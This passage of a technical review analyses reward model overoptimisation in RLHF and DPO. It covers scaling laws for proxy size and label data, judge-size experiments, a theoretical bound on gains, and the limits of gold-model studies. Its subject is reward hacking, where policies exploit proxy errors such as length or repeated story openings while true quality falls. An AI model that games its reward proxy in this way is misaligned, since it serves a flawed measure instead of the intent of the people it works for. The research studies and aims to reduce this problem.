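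Random error alone would not usually make true quality fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. True quality then still rises, by half a point on average for each extra point of score. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or the reward model makes systematic errors on unfamiliar responses. They think systematic errors are the main cause, and they interpret b as a measure of them. Since a limited model class and missing data can both produce such errors, we can't tell from the shape of the curve which one is responsible.

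The pattern also occurs when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of written criteria for judging an answer. In an experiment on medical questions in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score used for training kept rising to 72%.

### Size and data in the original experiment

Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, and varied the reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As the reward model grew, b fell smoothly for both methods, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, one value of a fitted every size. The formula therefore gives larger reward models a later and higher peak. The logarithmic trend can't continue forever, because b would eventually become negative and quality would rise without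 limit.

This is what the misspecification view predicts. With the same comparisons and a larger model class, overoptimisation did less harm. But as the previous section explained, larger models may also need fewer comparisons to learn the same preferences, and the size experiment can't separate the two effects.

The data experiments suggest that this second effect is real. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that point they all improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Repeating the same comparisons hardly helped. Guessing would give a validation loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes gave 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

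When the researchers kept the reward model at 12 million parameters and trained it on more data, gold scores rose and overoptimisation decreased. A reward model that small almost certainly can't reproduce a gold model with 6 billion parameters, but part of its error still came from a shortage of data. The constants a and b changed less regularly with data than with size.

Gao and colleagues also suspected, on evidence they describe as weak, that reward models with equal validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of how they reached that loss. If so, a developer could choose between a larger network and more comparisons on cost alone.

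Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This suggests that the reward model largely determines how far optimisation can go before quality falls, although the experiment covered only two policy sizes.

The fitted curve also predicts how much fresh labels would help. Suppose a developer splits reinforcement learning into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each on the current policy's responses. If a and b stay the same and the values of d for each round add up, the final gold score is b · d · log k higher than with a single round. In units of b · d, the second round adds 0.69, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29.

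Wolf and colleagues also found that later rounds brought smaller gains, though their most robust variant restarts the policy in every round, which doesn't match the assumption that distances add up. With a single round of labels, the gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats, but it stayed positive in the variants that restarted the policy and used new labels. Reward models with 160 million parameters consistently did better than those with 70 million. At the larger size, but not the smaller, averaging the scores of the reward models from all rounds came close to training one reward model on all the comparisons.

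### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the policy also serves as an implicit reward model of the kind Razin and colleagues studied. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on summarisation data. They used three loss functions and seven strengths of KL penalty, and GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the data set.

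Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, but the best-of-N formula, a quadratic in d, fitted them about equally well.

Under the same penalties, the smallest model drifted furthest from its starting point and began to deteriorate almost at once. The largest overoptimised less, and with one of the loss functions it did so little or not at all. These results can't isolate the effect of a larger reward model, because the larger network also generates better text.

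The analysis of length is more relevant to the question of model class. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the implicit reward a response's length could explain. Length explained much more in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones. At every size, it also explained more when the KL penalty kept the policy close to its starting point. They hypothesise that a model relies more on simple features when its capacity is limited, either by its size or by the penalty. This resembles the toy reward model from the first section, which could use length only linearly.

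The same work also gives an example of missing data. Suppose labellers split evenly between two responses that the starting policy writes equally often, and nobody has judged a third. A policy that writes each of the first two half the time minimises the DPO loss, but so does one that almost always writes the third. A larger network would not remove this ambiguity. In a small simulated task with a single comparison, training moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

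### Larger judges for stories

In the newest test of how reward model size affects optimisation, Raychev and colleagues trained generative reward models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to act as judges. The training data was about 21,800 pairs of stories labelled by a 32-billion-parameter gold model. A policy then repeatedly wrote two stories for a prompt, a judge chose the better one, and DPO trained the policy on that choice. The gold model compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons.

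With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that answered without reasoning, the average rating of the five best stages was 1,467 for a 4B judge, 1,513 for an 8B judge and 1,630 for a 14B judge. The gold model would prefer stories from the policy trained with the 14B judge to those from the policy trained with the 4B judge in about 72% of comparisons. Across all runs with non-reasoning judges, each doubling of judge size was associated with a gain of about 136 points, and each doubling of policy size with a gain of about 176. Judges much larger than the policy still improved it. The per-doubling estimates come from a six-coefficient fit to 16 runs, including those with reasoning judges, and no setting was repeated with a different seed.

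The training method could matter more than size. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size, but they produced a lower peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. An 8B reasoning judge also did slightly better than a 14B one. In a separate experiment, an intermediate checkpoint of a 4B reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3%.

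These results suggest that models with equal validation loss can differ in robustness, at least when their training methods differ. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found no relation between the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons and the quality of the policy among models of the same size. Errors on a few responses that the policy will favour matter more than many errors elsewhere, as the theory of misspecification amplification predicts.

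### A limit set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues didn't find a simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they argue, the largest possible gain in true quality grows like

√min(log M, K).

Their theory assumes a large collection of possible responses whose qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a new prompt with probability p. The developer chooses which pairs to compare without knowing the qualities or the prompt. The starting policy knows nothing about quality, so its responses are average. The theorem limits the gain of any policy, however it uses the labels, to

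σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

If p = 0.01 and there are 10,000 comparisons, the divergence sets the limit at 2σ when K = 2, and the data set it at 3.3σ when K = 20. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise the limit set by the data to only 4.5σ.

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. The first uses the divergence. For any positive number t, a standard inequality for KL divergence gives

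t · gain ≤ K + log E[e^(t(R − μ))],

where R is the quality of a response from the starting policy and μ is the average quality. For a normal distribution the last term is at most t²σ²/2. The gain is therefore at most K/t + tσ²/2, and the best choice of t turns this into σ√(2K). This is the same square-root growth that Gao and colleagues saw early in optimisation.

The second bound depends on the number of comparisons, M. These involve at most 2M different responses. Because qualities are independent, the labels give no information about any other response, so choosing an unlabelled response brings no expected gain. On average, at most 2pM of the labelled responses suit the new prompt, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of them. The expected maximum of m normal draws grows only like σ√(2 log m), because draws become much rarer with each further standard deviation above the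 mean. This gives the log(1 + 2pM) term.

A simple procedure comes close to the limit. With 5,000 comparisons, a developer can compare every pair among 100 responses and so learn their full ranking. The policy then draws a random subset of the suitable responses, with at most e^K members, and picks the best. The procedure ranks only about √(2M) responses instead of 2M, but the logarithm of √(2M) is half that of 2M, so for large M and K it reaches at least about 1/√2 of the upper bound. If labels are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry model, the developer can rank responses by their share of wins, and the result has the same form.

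The practical advice is to let the budget K grow like log(pM). With ten times as many comparisons, K can then rise by 2.3 nats, which for best-of-N means drawing about ten times as many samples. This uses information that a smaller budget would waste, without the risk of overoptimisation that a larger one brings.

The theory doesn't include a model class, so its limit comes entirely from the data and would apply to a reward model of any size. This makes it the clearest statement of the missing-data view. It doesn't predict that quality falls, because the best reward model under its assumptions gives every unlabelled response the average score, so a larger budget at worst brings no improvement. The decline in experiments must come from reward models that extrapolate and score some unfamiliar responses too high, like those in Zhu and colleagues' example of a poorly covered feature.

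### Testing the square-root-logarithmic law

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter language model generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 300 separate pairs per prompt. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For evaluation, the researchers drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached for any N. They repeated this with exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses to imitate ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

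They then fitted a + b · f(M) to the peak gains of ten reward models per setting, with four choices of f. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each fit explains. For the rows with noisy labels, the researchers drew each label from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed about a third of the labels.

| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
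| 0.6B, exact, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

With exact labels, the √log M form had an R² between 0.97 and 0.99 for every size and both methods. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish √log M from log M much less well, because each is almost a straight-line function of the other over this range. With exact labels, the researchers' tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies but found no significant difference for the smallest. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better.

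A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises log M only from 6.4 to 12.6 and √log M by a factor of 1.4. Doubling √log M from its starting value would take about 130 billion comparisons. Each fit includes a free constant a, so the measured gain need not have grown by a factor of exactly 1.4, and the experiment tests the shape of the curve rather than this ratio.

The experiment also differs from the theory in that all the evaluation prompts were new, so practically none of the responses that best-of-N chose from had a label. Under the theory, taken literally, unlabelled responses offer no gain. All of the measured gain therefore came from generalisation, which the theory represents only through p. Aouad and colleagues call p a "stylized measure" of how much the suitable answers to different prompts overlap, and hence of how well labels carry over to new prompts.

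Size could still matter, because the bound depends on p and M only through their product. If a larger reward model made each label useful for ten times as many new prompts, it would have the same effect on the bound as ten times the data. Neither the theory nor the experiment shows how p depends on size. Aouad and colleagues test which curve fits best for each proxy size separately, but this doesn't establish how much higher the larger proxies' peaks are. The R² values of 0.97 for the 4B proxy and 0.99 for the 0.6B one don't show which gained more.

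M increased only by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. The smallest training set covered only two prompts and the largest covered 1,000, so the curve may describe the value of new prompts better than the value of comparisons in general. A developer who collected more labels on the same prompts might see smaller gains, and one who chose responses as carefully as Dandapanthula and colleagues did might see much larger ones. The theorem does not cover choosing new pairs based on earlier labels.

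The range of optimisation was also limited. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of 8.0 nats, and no policy was trained. Reinforcement learning can reach much higher KL divergences, including those at which Wolf and colleagues saw scores collapse.

### What gold models leave out

Gold models make these experiments affordable, but they leave out some of the problems that developers face with human preferences. A gold model that scores each response separately can't produce cyclic preferences, and even the noisy labels in Aouad and colleagues' experiment follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Raychev and colleagues' gold model compares two stories at a time, so its labels could form cycles, but the Elo ratings put all the policies on a single scale, which would hide them. In both cases the labels come from a single model, so they can't show conflicts between groups of people. Even if larger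 reward models do better in such experiments, they may not do better where no set of scores fits people's preferences.

With a gold model, the true function is also a neural network, often one closely related to the proxy. Gao and colleagues built both from GPT-3 models, and Raychev and colleagues built both from Qwen3. Increasing the proxy's size then brings it closer to the kind of model that produced the labels. Human judgement may be harder to approximate by increasing size, so these experiments could overstate how quickly misspecification shrinks as proxies grow. This is less of a concern for Aouad and colleagues' experiments, because their gold model comes from a different family from their proxies.

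A gold model's judgements can also be wrong, particularly on the unusual responses that optimisation produces. In the riddle about holes and water, best-of-30,000 chose an answer about a pothole, and the gold model scored it above "A sponge". In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from a policy's highest-rated stage began with the same line. A different language model compared the best stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge. It chose the story from the policy trained with non-reasoning judges in 42 of 80 cases, too few to confirm the gold model's ranking.

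These experiments also can't measure the mismatch between labels and human intent, because they define quality by the gold model's judgement. In an online post about their work, Gao and colleagues suggest that most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right goal may come from this mismatch.
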